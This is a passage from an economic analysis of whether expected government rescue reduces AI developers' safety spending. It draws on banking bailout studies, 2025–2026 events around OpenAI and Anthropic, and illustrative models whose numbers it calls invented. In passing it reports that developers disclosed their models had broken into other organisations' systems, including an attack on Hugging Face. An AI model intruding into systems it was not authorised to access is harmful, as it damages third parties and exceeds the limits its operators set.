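Banks resemble AI developers more than towns do. Many have private owners, who keep the profits from risk in good years and may share the losses with the state in bad ones. A bank also chooses how much risk to take rather than whether to fail, and the risk only sometimes leads to failure.

*Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2012) estimates how expected support affected German banks between 1995 and 2006. Its data include every observed measure to preserve a bank's capital and every case in which a distressed bank left the market. Banks in trouble are the ones that need help, so a simple comparison would find that rescued banks were riskier even if expecting help had no effect on them. Dam and Koetter therefore looked for regional political factors that made a bailout more likely but did not otherwise affect a bank's risk, and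 tested whether banks took more risk where those factors made rescue more likely.

Dam and Koetter found that when a bank's expected chance of a bailout rose by two standard deviations, a large difference between banks, its probability of official distress rose from 6.6 to 9.4 percent. In an earlier version of the paper, they put the effect at 0.072 percentage points. If that figure is the effect of each percentage point of expected rescue, the two-standard-deviation rise equals about 39 percentage points in the chance of a bailout.

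The increase in distress is 42 percent. In the illustrative model, the remaining risk would rise by the same proportion if owners went from expecting no help to expecting the state to cover 30 percent of their loss. Safety spending would fall from $4.6bn to $3.9bn. This comparison gives only a sense of scale, because a bank's risk of distress is very different from an AI developer's risk of causing a disaster.

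The weak point is the assumption that regional politics affects bank risk only through the chance of a bailout. Local politicians often chair the boards of German savings banks and can influence how the banks use their earnings. Politics could therefore make a savings bank riskier directly, for instance if its chairman favoured loans to struggling local firms. In that case, the estimated effect of expected rescue would include some risk that came from political interference.

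German savings banks had government guarantees until a lawsuit led to the removal of those guarantees in 2001. This provides a cleaner test because the removal did not depend on how risky any particular savings bank had become. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2014) used data from the German Savings Banks Association for 1996 to 2006 to compare the banks' behaviour before and after the decision.

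The savings banks took less risk after they lost the guarantees. Gropp and colleagues also found that bond yields, the return that investors demand for lending to a bank, did not change in a control group. This makes it less likely that a general change in German banking explains the results. The removal of the guarantees is close to the kind of test that is missing for AI developers, in which a government withdraws protection while other conditions stay much the same.

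Savings banks still had some protection after they lost state backing. Their regional associations ran a mutual safety net, and by 2004 no German savings bank had ever failed. Banks that still expected help from each other would change their behaviour less than banks with no protection, so the result may understate the effect of removing every form of rescue. But the associations also had more reason to supervise their members once the state no longer backed them, which could explain part of the banks' greater caution.

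Lenders can also become less careful. Normally, when a firm becomes riskier, its lenders worry about repayment and the price of its debt falls. Hett and Schmidt measured how closely the price of US firms' debt followed their share price during the 2008 financial crisis, and how this depended on each firm's risk. The connection between risk and the price of debt weakened after the rescue of the investment bank Bear Stearns and almost disappeared after another investment bank, Lehman Brothers, failed. The effect was strongest for investment banks and large financial institutions, and there was no comparable effect for firms outside finance.

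Lenders relaxed after the government let Lehman fail. Large rescues followed within days, and investors could conclude that the government would not allow another such failure. A single refusal to rescue can therefore strengthen the expectation of rescue if its consequences are bad enough. There was no effect outside finance, so investors in AI developers may not have drawn the same conclusion from the bank rescues.

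### When a guarantee can make owners more careful

A guarantee can also reduce risk by giving owners more to lose. Tito Cordella and Eduardo Levy Yeyati argued in 2003 that if the state promises to save banks during a general economic crisis, each bank can expect to survive longer and earn more profits. Its owners then have a stronger reason not to lose those profits through recklessness. Evans and Gilpatric's analysis of firms in financial distress depends on the same fear of losing future profits.

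Let π be a firm's yearly profit, ρ the rate at which its owners discount later profits, and h the yearly chance that an event beyond its control closes it. The value of its future profits is roughly

V = π/(ρ + h)

Suppose a developer earns $10bn a year, ρ is 10 percent and the annual chance that a financial crisis closes it, h, is also 10 percent. Its future profits, V, are worth $50bn. If the state protects it from financial crises, h falls to zero and V rises to $100bn. The developer also has $200bn in assets, so this protection raises the amount its owners could lose in an AI disaster from $250bn to $300bn. In the illustrative model, they respond by raising safety spending from $5.1bn to $5.4bn.

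This gain depends on the state rescuing the developer only from events it did not cause. If the owners also expect the state to cover a sixth of their losses after an AI disaster the developer caused, the amount they could lose falls back to $250bn and safety spending returns to $5.1bn. If they expect it to cover half, they spend $4.0bn, less than they would without any guarantee. To preserve the gain, a government would have to determine during a crisis whether the developer had caused it, and owners would have to believe that the government could do so.

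In a 2011 study of banks in OECD countries, Reint Gropp, Hendrik Hakenes and Isabel Schnabel found no sign that guarantees led the protected banks to take more risk, except when the state owned them. In private banks, the desire to keep future profits or stricter supervision of protected banks could have cancelled out the moral hazard.

The removal of the German guarantees suggests the opposite. Lenders tend to charge a bank more when the state no longer protects them, which lowers the bank's future profits. If the fear of losing profits had the stronger effect on risk-taking, the savings banks should have taken more risk after 2001, but they took less. However, German savings banks are public institutions, and the 2011 study found that guarantees increased risk only in state-owned banks. The savings banks may therefore be a poor guide to private firms. Dam and Koetter's evidence covers the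 whole German banking industry, so it is more relevant to private owners, but it depends on stronger assumptions.

Research on deposit insurance, which guarantees customers' savings by law, gives mixed results too. Most studies find that the insurance increases risk, and Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache (2002) found that it made banking crises more likely. Overall, the evidence suggests that moral hazard is the stronger effect in banking, but not for every kind of bank or guarantee.

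### Conditions that AI developers do not share

Swedish municipalities and Newfoundland's towns learned what to expect from the state through repeated rescues. AI developers have no such history, so their owners have to guess from how other industries were treated, and different owners may guess differently. Researchers used past rescues to infer expectations in Sweden, but they cannot do the same for AI developers. A first rescue could change every developer's expectations at once, much as the rescue of Bear Stearns affected lenders to other large financial firms.

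Repeated requests for rescue also give a government a reason to refuse. The Swedish government dealt with hundreds of municipalities and could hope that refusing one would discourage the others from relying on rescue. There are only a few leading AI developers, and a government may expect to face a major AI disaster once or not at all. It would then suffer all the harm of refusing but have few later cases in which a reputation for strictness could help. AI developers may therefore have less evidence that a rescue would come, while the government would find it harder to refuse one.

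German savings banks had a visible guarantee that ended at a known time. An AI developer could have at most an implicit guarantee, which is support that people expect even though no law promises it and nobody has paid for it. Researchers might detect one by comparing the interest rate a developer pays with the rate its finances alone would justify. But lenders also accept low rates when they expect rapid growth, so a low rate would be weak evidence. A sudden rise in the rate after a government ruled out help would be stronger evidence.

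Money can repair most of the losses in these cases. After a government pays off a town's debt or gives a bank new capital, the town or bank can continue much as before. This evidence is therefore most relevant to large financial losses and interrupted services, and least relevant to AI disasters that no state could repair.

The effect of an expected rescue also depends on who receives the money. Rescuing a town usually helps the residents who benefited from its overspending, because they cannot lose the town to new owners. But a state can rescue a company's customers or victims and still let its shareholders lose everything. If an AI developer's owners expected that kind of rescue, they would have almost as much reason to prevent a disaster as if they expected none. They would take less care only to the extent that public money reduced the claims against them or protected the value of their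 shares.

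## What state support an AI developer could expect after a serious incident

A government could help an AI developer that runs out of money or one that causes a disaster, but for different reasons and in different ways. Either can happen without the other. Public debate about bailouts mostly concerns commercial failure, in which lenders and suppliers lose what the developer owes them. Disasters matter more for safety spending because the developer may have to compensate the victims.

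Anthropic's finances show that an AI developer could survive a costly accident, or go bankrupt without one. The company held $112.4bn in cash and $19.3bn in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi. It could have paid a $20bn claim after an accident with about 15 percent of that money. By November, it had also committed to spending about $900bn, nearly all of it on data centres, electricity and computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026). Nearly $70bn of this was due within 12 months. If demand for Claude collapsed, these commitments could bankrupt Anthropic even if its models had never harmed anybody.

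A developer that expects the state to pay its lenders after a commercial failure has a reason to borrow and build more, but little direct reason to test its models less. Testing seems less worthwhile if the developer expects the state to pay the victims of an accident. A disaster can also lead to commercial failure, because compensation claims and lost customers could bankrupt the developer.

### Who gains from each form of support

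People call many kinds of public help a bailout, but the effects on owners and managers depend on the kind of help. In 2009 the US government paid to keep General Motors running through bankruptcy. The old shareholders lost almost everything, and the chief executive resigned at the government's request.

| Form of support | Owners | Managers |
|---|---|---|
| Loan or guarantee | Gain if the terms are better than private lenders would offer | Usually keep their jobs |
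| Purchase of new shares | Gain if the state pays more than the shares are worth | Keep their jobs unless the state demands changes |
| Compensation of victims | Gain if the state does not recover the money from the developer | Gain, because the company is under less pressure |
| Lenient enforcement | Gain by avoiding fines and restrictions | Gain, especially if they avoid personal penalties |
| Takeover | Lose their shares, or receive whatever the law requires the state to pay | Often lose their jobs |

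These differences can be large in the illustrative model from the first section. Suppose the developer is worth $300bn and a disaster would cost its owners $200bn ($120bn in compensation and $80bn in lost business). The next table shows how the developer's safety spending depends on what its owners expect to happen after a disaster. All the numbers are invented.

| What the owners expect | Their loss in a disaster | Safety spending |
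|---|---|---|
| No help | $200bn | $4.6bn |
| An emergency loan on easy terms, which saves them $12bn | $188bn | $4.5bn |
| A share purchase in which the state overpays by $20bn | $180bn | $4.4bn |
| The state pays half of the compensation | $140bn | $3.9bn |
| The state pays all of the compensation | $80bn | $2.8bn |
| A takeover without payment | $300bn | $5.4bn |

The loan in the table is for $80bn over five years, at three percentage points below the private interest rate. It has little effect because the owners must repay it. If no private lender would help and the company would otherwise close, the same loan would be worth much more to the owners.

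Owners who expect a takeover after a disaster spend more on safety, because they would also lose the $100bn they would otherwise keep. In the United States, however, the Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property. The government could more easily take the owners' shares as a condition of emergency funding that the company needed.

Managers' incentives differ from those of owners. A chief executive who would lose their job and reputation after any disaster has reason to be cautious even if the company would receive a payment. But Trout cites research on organisations which suggests that managers often neglect very rare accidents, because investors judge them on quarterly earnings and they hold their positions for so few years that any disaster will probably happen under a successor.

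The state can also help a developer without giving it money, by sending emergency teams to contain the damage or awarding contracts that help an important industry recover. The companies responsible for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill relied on the government's emergency services and funds, but Trout concludes after a brief look at the case that they received little free help. If the state later recovers its costs, the developer benefits from a faster response but still pays for the damage.

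### The "backstop" remark and the denials

Federal support for OpenAI became a public controversy in November 2025, when Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, suggested to the Wall Street Journal that the government could provide a "backstop" for its financing. She then withdrew the remark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*, Altman said that the government should not guarantee or bail out companies, and that the market would deal with OpenAI if its bets were wrong. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, also ruled out a bailout and said that if one leading developer failed, others would take its place.

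Sacks's answer makes sense for a commercial failure, since customers could move to another developer. It is less relevant to a disaster, because that developer would have no obligation to compensate the victims.

Altman distinguished between the two events. In an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen that autumn, he had said that the government would end up as the insurer of last resort for AI. After Friar's backstop remark, he explained that he had meant catastrophes only a government could deal with, such as a huge cyberattack carried out with AI, and that the government should not write insurance policies for AI companies. Altman came closer than Friar to saying he expected help after serious harm, but he could expect the government to deal with a disaster without expecting it to pay OpenAI's share of the damages.

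OpenAI had also asked the White House for "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees" to expand industrial capacity, according to a letter quoted by The Decoder. In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Leicht mentions a related request to extend a tax credit for chip manufacturing to the AI supply chain. He considers such proposals helpful and complains that critics misrepresented them as attempts to get a bailout.

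Help of this kind goes mainly to suppliers and does not depend on an accident. OpenAI would benefit from cheaper or more plentiful equipment. If demand for AI collapsed, a state that had guaranteed a supplier's loans would lose money, but OpenAI's shareholders would not recover their investment. The letter is therefore evidence that OpenAI wanted the state to share the financial risk of building AI infrastructure, but not that it expected help paying compensation after a disaster.

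Senator Elizabeth Warren nevertheless pressed the question of whether taxpayers could end up paying for the company's losses. Her concern was reasonable, because a government can easily rule out a bailout before there is a crisis. The denial may still have some effect. Leicht thinks the controversy made a bailout harder, because the administration had publicly committed itself against one and critics would watch for any attempt to revive the idea.

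### Talks on a public stake

In 2026 the discussion moved from loans to shares. The Decoder reported in June that OpenAI and the Trump administration had been talking for more than a year about a government stake in the company. The shares would go into a fund that paid American citizens, but the two sides had not agreed on terms. In July, Ziady (2026), in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had suggested the leading American AI companies each contribute 5 percent of their shares to a fund similar to Alaska's, which invests the state's oil wealth. OpenAI's contribution would have been worth about $42.6bn, and the plan might have required an act of Congress.

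The Decoder warns that a government with shares in AI companies would have a direct financial reason to rescue them. The larger the stake, the stronger that reason. Suppose an accident halved OpenAI's value from $852bn to $426bn, and a $100bn rescue would restore it. A government with 5 percent of the shares would see their value rise by $21.3bn, so it would lose money on the rescue. With 50 percent, the rise would be $213bn. The government would break even with about 23 percent.

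Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a stake of about that larger size. His bill would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent, payable in shares, on the largest AI companies and give the government votes and board seats. The stake would give the government more reason to rescue a company after an accident, but it would also let the government insist on more safety spending beforehand.

A 5 percent stake could still have political effects. If every citizen received payments from the fund, a developer's collapse would cost voters money, and they might demand a rescue that made no financial sense. The Decoder points out that a close relationship with the government could also protect a developer from regulation. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, similarly suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their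 struggle to make a profit. Protection from regulation may affect safety spending more than protection from bankruptcy, because it could help a developer even after an accident that did not threaten its survival.

In October, Anthropic said it would put 5 percent of its shares into a company-owned fund if its shareholders agreed. The fund could give money to charities or directly to particular groups of people, according to L.A. Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026). The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) adds that the board could contribute another 2 percent each time the company's value rose by half above a set level. The government would own none of these shares, so the fund would not give it a shareholder's reason to rescue Anthropic.

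Elon Musk promised to give one share in SpaceX, which owns xAI, to every child in the United States. Shares for all of the roughly 73 million children would be worth close to $11bn. That is a small part of a company worth well over $1 trillion, but it would give tens of millions of families a financial interest in the company's survival.

### Whether leading developers are too important to fail

Trout calls the moral hazard that comes from free government help "charity hazard". For it to arise in AI, a disaster must be large enough to trigger an emergency response, and the government must consider the industry important enough to the economy or national security to support afterwards. Trout thinks AI meets the first condition until experts can rule out more of the catastrophes they warn about, such as criminals using AI to make biological weapons or AI agents shutting down critical infrastructure.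 He considers the second increasingly likely to hold, because administrations of both parties have come to treat AI as vital.

However, both conditions could be true without benefiting the owners of the developer that caused the disaster. The government could deal with the emergency and keep the data centres running under new owners, leaving the old shareholders with nothing. The conditions also concern the whole industry, while a developer's safety spending depends on what its own owners expect to lose. As long as there are several leading developers, the government can protect the industry without protecting every company in it.

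Leicht explains why that may be difficult in practice. AI companies have driven much of the recent rise in the American stock market, and no president wants to be blamed for a crash. OpenAI has also made deals with so many businesses and foreign governments that its failure would hurt powerful groups, who might ask the government to save it. Finally, AI is becoming more valuable as an economic input and a strategic resource, and many people treat OpenAI as almost synonymous with it. Even a government that cared only about AI might struggle to save it without also saving OpenAI. The Open Markets Institute, a Washington group that campaigns against monopolies, similarly argues that leading AI companies are becoming too important to fail.

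Other companies now have large financial ties to AI developers. OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's $638bn in contractual obligations, according to The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*. S&P, a credit rating agency, lowered Oracle's rating to one step above junk and warned that a collapse of OpenAI would leave Oracle with data centres it could not fill. The chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom are also exposed because they have guaranteed billions of dollars in loans to companies that buy their hardware and rent it to AI developers, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation*.

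Leicht doubts a bailout is likely. He argues that governments save companies for their jobs or strategic value, not for their stock market value. The carmakers rescued in 2008 and 2009 employed many people in politically important states, and the aircraft maker Lockheed, rescued in 1971, was essential to the military. OpenAI employs comparatively few people, mostly in California. If the AI boom ended because revenue fell short, that would also weaken the claim that AI was strategically important.

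He also argues that much of the planned spending is on data centres and chips that do not exist yet, and that other businesses could use most of the existing ones. AI companies are also unpopular, he argues, so a politician who saved one could lose votes for it at the next election. S&P's warning about Oracle partly contradicts his argument about data centres, because finding new users for them takes time and Oracle has less use for spare capacity than Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

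These arguments change when a developer fails because it has caused serious harm. The government might still consider AI strategically important after a disaster caused by a very capable model, since the disaster would not suggest that the technology was useless. It might even want to keep the developer's researchers in the country and its models out of foreign control. But voters would be much angrier than after an ordinary bankruptcy and less willing to accept help for the people responsible.

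Trout also notes that a regulatory backlash and a bailout are partly alternatives, so anyone who expects a backlash should expect less charity hazard. A government could still do some of both. If the owners in the earlier example expected the state to pay half of the $120bn in compensation and impose restrictions that cost them $60bn, the two effects would cancel out, and the developer would spend $4.6bn on safety, the same as if the owners expected neither.

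### Nationalising developers that fail

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have proposed that the government nationalise AI developers that fail. The public would then own the models and computers it had paid to save. This would prevent the worst outcome for taxpayers, in which they cover the losses while private owners keep the company and its future profits.

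The proposal would discourage owners from counting on a bailout, but it would not necessarily deter them more than bankruptcy does. Shares in a developer that has already failed are worth little, so its owners lose little more when the state takes them. In the earlier example, the takeover raised safety spending because the company was still worth $100bn after the disaster. A rule that applied only to failed companies would let the owners keep that value.

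Nationalisation could also make it easier to refuse a bailout, as did the bankruptcy procedure that kept the hospital open in the earlier bailout game. If officials had a plan to take over a developer and keep its models available, they could let the shareholders lose their whole investment without interrupting the service. The plan would work best for a developer with a valuable product and too much debt. If a dangerous model had caused a disaster, the government might need to shut the model down instead, and many of the staff who understood it could leave.

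A government that expects to pay anyway can offer support openly and ask for something in return. Under the US terrorism insurance scheme, for example, the state shares insurers' losses from large attacks. Trout reports that the scheme got more businesses to buy private insurance. However, its charges do not reward care, because they are essentially flat and the government collects them only after an attack. A comparison with similar schemes in other rich countries found evidence that the US scheme led insurers to take less care.

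### How the US government treated developers in 2026

The government had already shown in June that it was willing to impose losses on a leading developer. It placed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against them, according to Fortune (2026). The government lifted the controls at the end of the month after negotiations. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners, as Ziady reports.

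These restrictions came before the companies disclosed in July that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, so they were not a response to those incidents. They suggest that the government took AI's strategic importance seriously, as Trout's condition requires, but they also show that a government can treat a strategically important company harshly.

The Pentagon moved at least two-thirds of its AI work away from Anthropic's models after a dispute over their military use, and said it would no longer depend on a single provider. A government that buys from several developers can more easily let one of them fail, because the others can take over its work. In October, however, Anthropic committed $150m to a programme that lets researchers at more than 15 federal science agencies use Claude, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Secures BB+ Credit Rating*. Wider use of Claude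 in federal agencies could make the government more reluctant to let Anthropic fail.

After July, AI developers faced a federal investigation. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), Anthropic's prospectus disclosed a demand for information from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September that the agency was investigating several AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so the incidents did not start the investigation, though they may have added to it.

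The White House preferred voluntary commitments, such as the September accord with AI companies. The National reports that President Trump opposed AI regulation because he thought it would disadvantage the United States against China, and that he called public anxiety about AI a "hoax".

A developer could reasonably conclude from this that the government would be lenient after a moderate accident. Lenient enforcement reduces the owners' expected losses, just as a payment would, and does not require a vote in Congress. But the export controls are evidence against expecting leniency, and the same president approved of both policies within four months. How the government treats a developer may depend more on the developer's relationship with the administration at the time than on any general rule.

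None of these measures gave a developer money to cover the harm its models had done. The incidents were also too small to show whether the government would do so, because the companies could pay for the damage themselves and nobody had to decide whether to let one fail.

### Borrowing costs and company filings as measures of expected rescue

If lenders expect the state to rescue a company, they should charge it less interest. For banks, Moody's and Fitch publish both an assessment of the bank's own strength and a rating that can include government support. The difference roughly measures the help the agency expects. Moody's, S&P and Fitch had not published ratings for Anthropic by late November, and Wall Street expected them to rate its debt as junk, one or two steps below investment grade. A smaller agency, Kroll, rated the company BB+ in June, one step below investment grade, but Kroll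 had limited financial information and relied on a scoring system. That rating alone does not show whether Kroll allowed for state support.

Anthropic's loans offer a more direct comparison. CoinGape reports that a $35bn financing package for chips had a senior part, which Broadcom guaranteed, and a junior part of about $4.4bn, which depended on Anthropic's own ability to pay. The interest rate was 5.75 percent on the senior debt and 8.5 percent on the junior debt, a difference of $121m a year on $4.4bn. Part of that difference is due to junior lenders being repaid last, but lenders evidently did not consider possible government help nearly as good as Broadcom's written guarantee.

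Yields on junior debt from Anthropic's financing deals rose above 10 percent as investors reacted to the company's spending commitments, according to Hindustan Times. When lenders expect a rescue, the price of a company's debt responds less to its risks, as Hett and Schmidt found for large financial firms in 2008. Anthropic's junior lenders still seem to worry about its risks. They may expect some state help and might have demanded a higher yield if they expected none. Or they may expect the state to protect other creditors but not them.

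An implicit guarantee could be valuable even if it only improved a developer's credit rating. Anthropic has a $15bn credit line whose interest rate depends on the company's rating. The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026) reports that Anthropic would pay 0.75 percentage points above a benchmark rate if it were rated A, and 1.25 points above it if it were rated BBB-. If the prospect of a rescue raised its rating from BBB- to A, Anthropic would save up to $75m a year on this credit line alone.

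Comparing Anthropic with SpaceX does not isolate that effect. The three large agencies gave SpaceX investment-grade ratings in June, according to The Spokesman-Review's *SpaceX gets investment-grade ratings with stable outlook from top agencies*. S&P described its space and satellite internet businesses as strong and its AI business as a source of uncertainty. SpaceX may also be important to the government, but its established businesses are enough to explain why its rating is better than Anthropic's.

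Sacks's denial in November 2025 could have provided a cleaner test, but OpenAI had no publicly traded bonds whose price could react. All of these measures also mainly concern whether a company can repay its debts, so they reveal little about who would compensate the victims of a disaster. They reveal nothing about the most extreme risks because, as thezvi remarks, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

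Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. The company told investors that it could face large uninsured losses. It has also promised to cover some other parties' losses without limit, according to Sellers. These warnings suggest that the owners would bear at least some of the cost. However, companies use this part of a prospectus to describe dangers, not help they hope to receive, so the warnings are weak evidence about whether Anthropic expects a rescue.

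Developers' public statements are not a reliable measure of whether they expect a rescue either. Leicht argues that OpenAI benefits from seeming too big to fail even if no bailout comes, because the impression reassures investors and discourages politicians from withdrawing their support. A company could therefore encourage the belief that it would be rescued without holding that belief itself. After the reaction to Friar's remark, a company that did expect a rescue would also have good reason not to say so.

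Trout argues that expecting a rescue could make developers less careful, while Leicht is concerned with investment and policy. Neither connects that expectation to any particular decision about testing, safety staff or the release of a model, and neither do the reports on the backstop remark, the public stake and Anthropic's debt. But Anthropic does link safety testing to its competitive position in its prospectus, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

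## How competition and expected rescue affect each other

More competition between AI developers may intensify the race and also make a state rescue less likely, because a government can more easily let one developer fail when others can replace it. These two effects would push safety spending in opposite directions. Economists have found a similar link between competition and rescue in local government, where competition for investment can make officials less willing to save failing firms.

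### Competition that makes rescue more expensive

In *Federalism and the Soft Budget Constraint*, Qian and Roland (1998) assume that a government weighs the political benefit of saving an inefficient project against the economic cost. Competition among local governments for mobile capital raises that cost, because money spent on a bailout could have attracted investment.

Suppose a province has $100m to spend. It can keep a failing steelworks open, which officials value at $120m because of the jobs and votes it saves, or build a road worth $110m to local people. Without competition, it saves the steelworks. Now suppose the road would also attract a car factory from another province, adding $20m to the road's value. The road is then worth $130m, so the province lets the steelworks close. Competition can therefore convince managers that the province will refuse a rescue, even when a promise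 to refuse would not, and this gives them more reason to control their costs.

The country gains less than the province because the factory would otherwise have opened somewhere else. The same kind of competition leads towns to provide too few services in Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model, so it can reduce useful public spending as well as wasteful bailouts.

In Guo's model, if towns are spread evenly on a scale of need and the cost of the first dollar of rescue is just high enough that the government helps only the neediest half, doubling that cost limits help to the neediest quarter. Doubling it again limits help to the neediest eighth. Competition for capital could therefore make rescues rarer, though with need spread this way the neediest towns could still expect one.

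Qian and Roland describe a second restraint. If the central government controls the money supply while local governments control spending, their interests conflict, which may make bailouts harder to obtain. In the 1996 working paper, they used both effects to interpret China's transition to a market economy.

However, competition can weaken local finances even if it makes governments less willing to rescue firms. *Fiscal competition, soft budget constraints and local fiscal sustainability* reports that competition between local governments over taxes or spending made their finances significantly less sustainable. Reliance on land revenue and on urban investment bonds, which fund local development, had a similar effect. A government that cuts taxes to attract investors may therefore be more likely to need a rescue itself.

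Mobile investment can also make governments more willing to save firms. Exbrayat, Madiès and Riou (2019), in *A simple model of corporate bailouts in a globalized economy*, study inefficient, immobile domestic firms that compete with foreign firms in the same market. A bailout reduces the government's corporate tax revenue if the foreign firms cannot move either, but may increase it if they can. Tax competition therefore reduces the public services lost to a bailout, which is the opposite of Qian and Roland's result.

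In both of these models, the competing governments would also pay for a rescue. AI developers compete with each other and would receive the money, so they are more like regions that hope for help from a central government. Breuillé, Madiès and Taugourdeau (2006) analysed that case in *Does tax competition soften regional budget constraint?* Their regions compete with each other for taxable activity and also share it with the central government. They found that this competition does not change the central government's best grant, but hardens regions' budgets as long as regional debt is not too heavy.

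In a companion article, *Un modèle d'endettement régional avec contrainte budgétaire molle*, Breuillé and colleagues explain that regions expect help because the central government wants to transfer money between them. A government has no comparable wish to make AI developers equal. The result therefore offers some support for the idea that competition can discipline those who hope for a rescue, but the reason would have to be different for AI.

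### How easily one developer can replace another

Competition can weaken the case for rescuing an AI developer because its customers have substitutes. Sacks relied on this argument when he ruled out a federal bailout. If five companies offer similar models and one goes bankrupt, its customers can move to the other four. With only two companies, the government may worry that the survivor cannot serve everyone or will raise its prices.

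The two effects of a new rival on safety spending can cancel out. In the illustrative model, suppose new rivals raise the full cost of a dollar of safety spending from $1.50 to $2, while owners come to expect the state to cover a third of their losses instead of half. Safety spending stays at $2.4bn. An observer might conclude that neither competition nor expected rescue mattered, although both had changed considerably.

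The number of companies is only a rough guide to how replaceable each one is. Choi and colleagues point out that AI agents learn their users' preferences and habits, so a customer who switches loses that personalisation and may have to retrain systems or replace connected software. If a hospital needs six months to switch, the existence of four other developers does little to help it in the week its supplier fails. The first developer to win a customer also keeps it for longer when switching is difficult. Difficulty in switching can therefore intensify the race as well as strengthen the case for a rescue.

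A lead in capabilities could also both strengthen a developer's competitive position and make the state more likely to rescue it. A developer with better internal models can use them to build the next version faster, and Choi and colleagues cite research suggesting that this could keep widening its lead. The leader would then be the hardest company to replace, so the expectation of rescue could make leading more valuable. If lenders charged the leader half a percentage point less on $100bn of debt because they expected the state to support it, leading would be worth an extra $500m a year.

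Mergers between AI developers would probably weaken the race but lead the remaining developers to expect rescue more. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, based on her work with Bueno de Mesquita and Polborn on how the number of firms affects the race. The expectation of rescue complicates this suggestion, because the remaining developers would be harder to replace and could reasonably take early support as a sign that more would follow.

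Substitutes matter much less after a disaster, because the victims need emergency help no matter how many other developers there are. If that help reduces the claims against the developer, its owners benefit even when it has many competitors.

### When many developers fail together

Other developers cannot replace a failed company if they are failing too. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007) studied this problem in banking in *Too many to fail*. When only a few banks fail, the surviving banks can buy them. When many fail, it is better for the regulator to rescue some or all of them. Banks can expect this, so they have a reason to take similar risks so that if they fail, they fail together.

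Suppose two banks each have a 10 percent chance of failing in a year, and the state helps only if both fail. If they lend to unrelated industries, both fail in 1 percent of years. If they lend to the same industry and always fail together, both fail in 10 percent. Copying the other bank raises each bank's chance of rescue by nine percentage points, but it removes a 9 percent chance of surviving alone and buying the failed rival cheaply. Each bank will copy the other if a rescue is worth more to its owners than a cheap purchase, which makes a joint failure ten times as likely.

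In the 2004 version of the paper, Acharya and Yorulmazer suggest selling failed banks to survivors at a discount and partly nationalising the banks the state rescues. In the example, the discount makes surviving alone more valuable, and nationalisation makes a rescue less valuable.

Small banks have the strongest reason to copy others, because they can expect help mainly when many other banks are in trouble, whereas a large bank may hope for rescue because of its size. Similarly, a small AI developer could expect no help if it failed alone but some help if the whole industry collapsed. Sacks's argument about replacements would not count against a rescue in that case.

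AI developers could fail together for financial or technical reasons. They buy chips from the same few manufacturers and depend on investors who have similar expectations of future demand for AI. If demand turned out much lower than expected, several developers at once might be unable to pay for their data centres. Developers also build their models in similar ways. Choi and colleagues note that a few underlying models may pass the same flaws to nearly all AI systems, and that one fault could disrupt many organisations in finance or healthcare at the same time.

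One company's accident can also damage its competitors' business. Trout recounts that Japan shut nearly all of its nuclear reactors for several years after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. If a government banned all AI models similar to one that had caused a disaster, a single failure could become a crisis for the whole industry. The government might then have to choose between supporting several developers and losing much of the country's AI capacity.

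Developers would use similar methods even if no government had ever saved a company, because researchers change employers, publish results and copy what works. Similar methods alone are therefore not evidence that developers expect a rescue. But the similarity affects both expected rescue and competition, because it makes joint failure more likely and, in Choi and colleagues' model, strengthens the temptation to release early. They suggest that governments could discourage premature releases by limiting this similarity, but acknowledge that policymakers may have few ways to do so. More varied methods would also leave more developers able to take over after one failed.

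### How a guarantee for one firm affects its rivals

A government that protects one developer could make the others less careful. Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel (2011), in *Competition, Risk-shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies*, found that government guarantees strongly increased risk-taking among the competitors of protected banks in OECD countries. They used credit ratings to estimate which banks people expected the state to save, then measured how each bank's risk-taking varied with the market share of its protected competitors.

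In *Banks without Parachutes*, Hakenes and Schnabel explain how a bank that expects a bailout can expand and compete harder for deposits. Its unprotected rivals must then pay savers more or lose them, so they earn less on each loan and take more risk in response. This fits the argument that owners are more careful when they have large future profits to protect.

The same could happen if the US government supported only OpenAI. Cheaper loans could let OpenAI buy more chips and lower its prices, which would reduce other developers' profits. Those developers could then spend less on safety, even though they expected no rescue themselves. If a rival with $200bn in assets and $100bn in expected future profits saw those profits fall by half, its safety spending in the illustrative model would fall from $5.4bn to $5.1bn. If the stronger competition also raised the cost of each safety dollar from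 $1 to $1.50, spending would fall to $4.2bn.

This makes the effect of a guarantee hard to measure. Researchers would normally compare developers the state protects with those it does not. But if the guarantee also reduces safety spending at the unprotected companies, the comparison will understate the effect, or even make it look as though protection makes a developer safer.

### Rivalry between states

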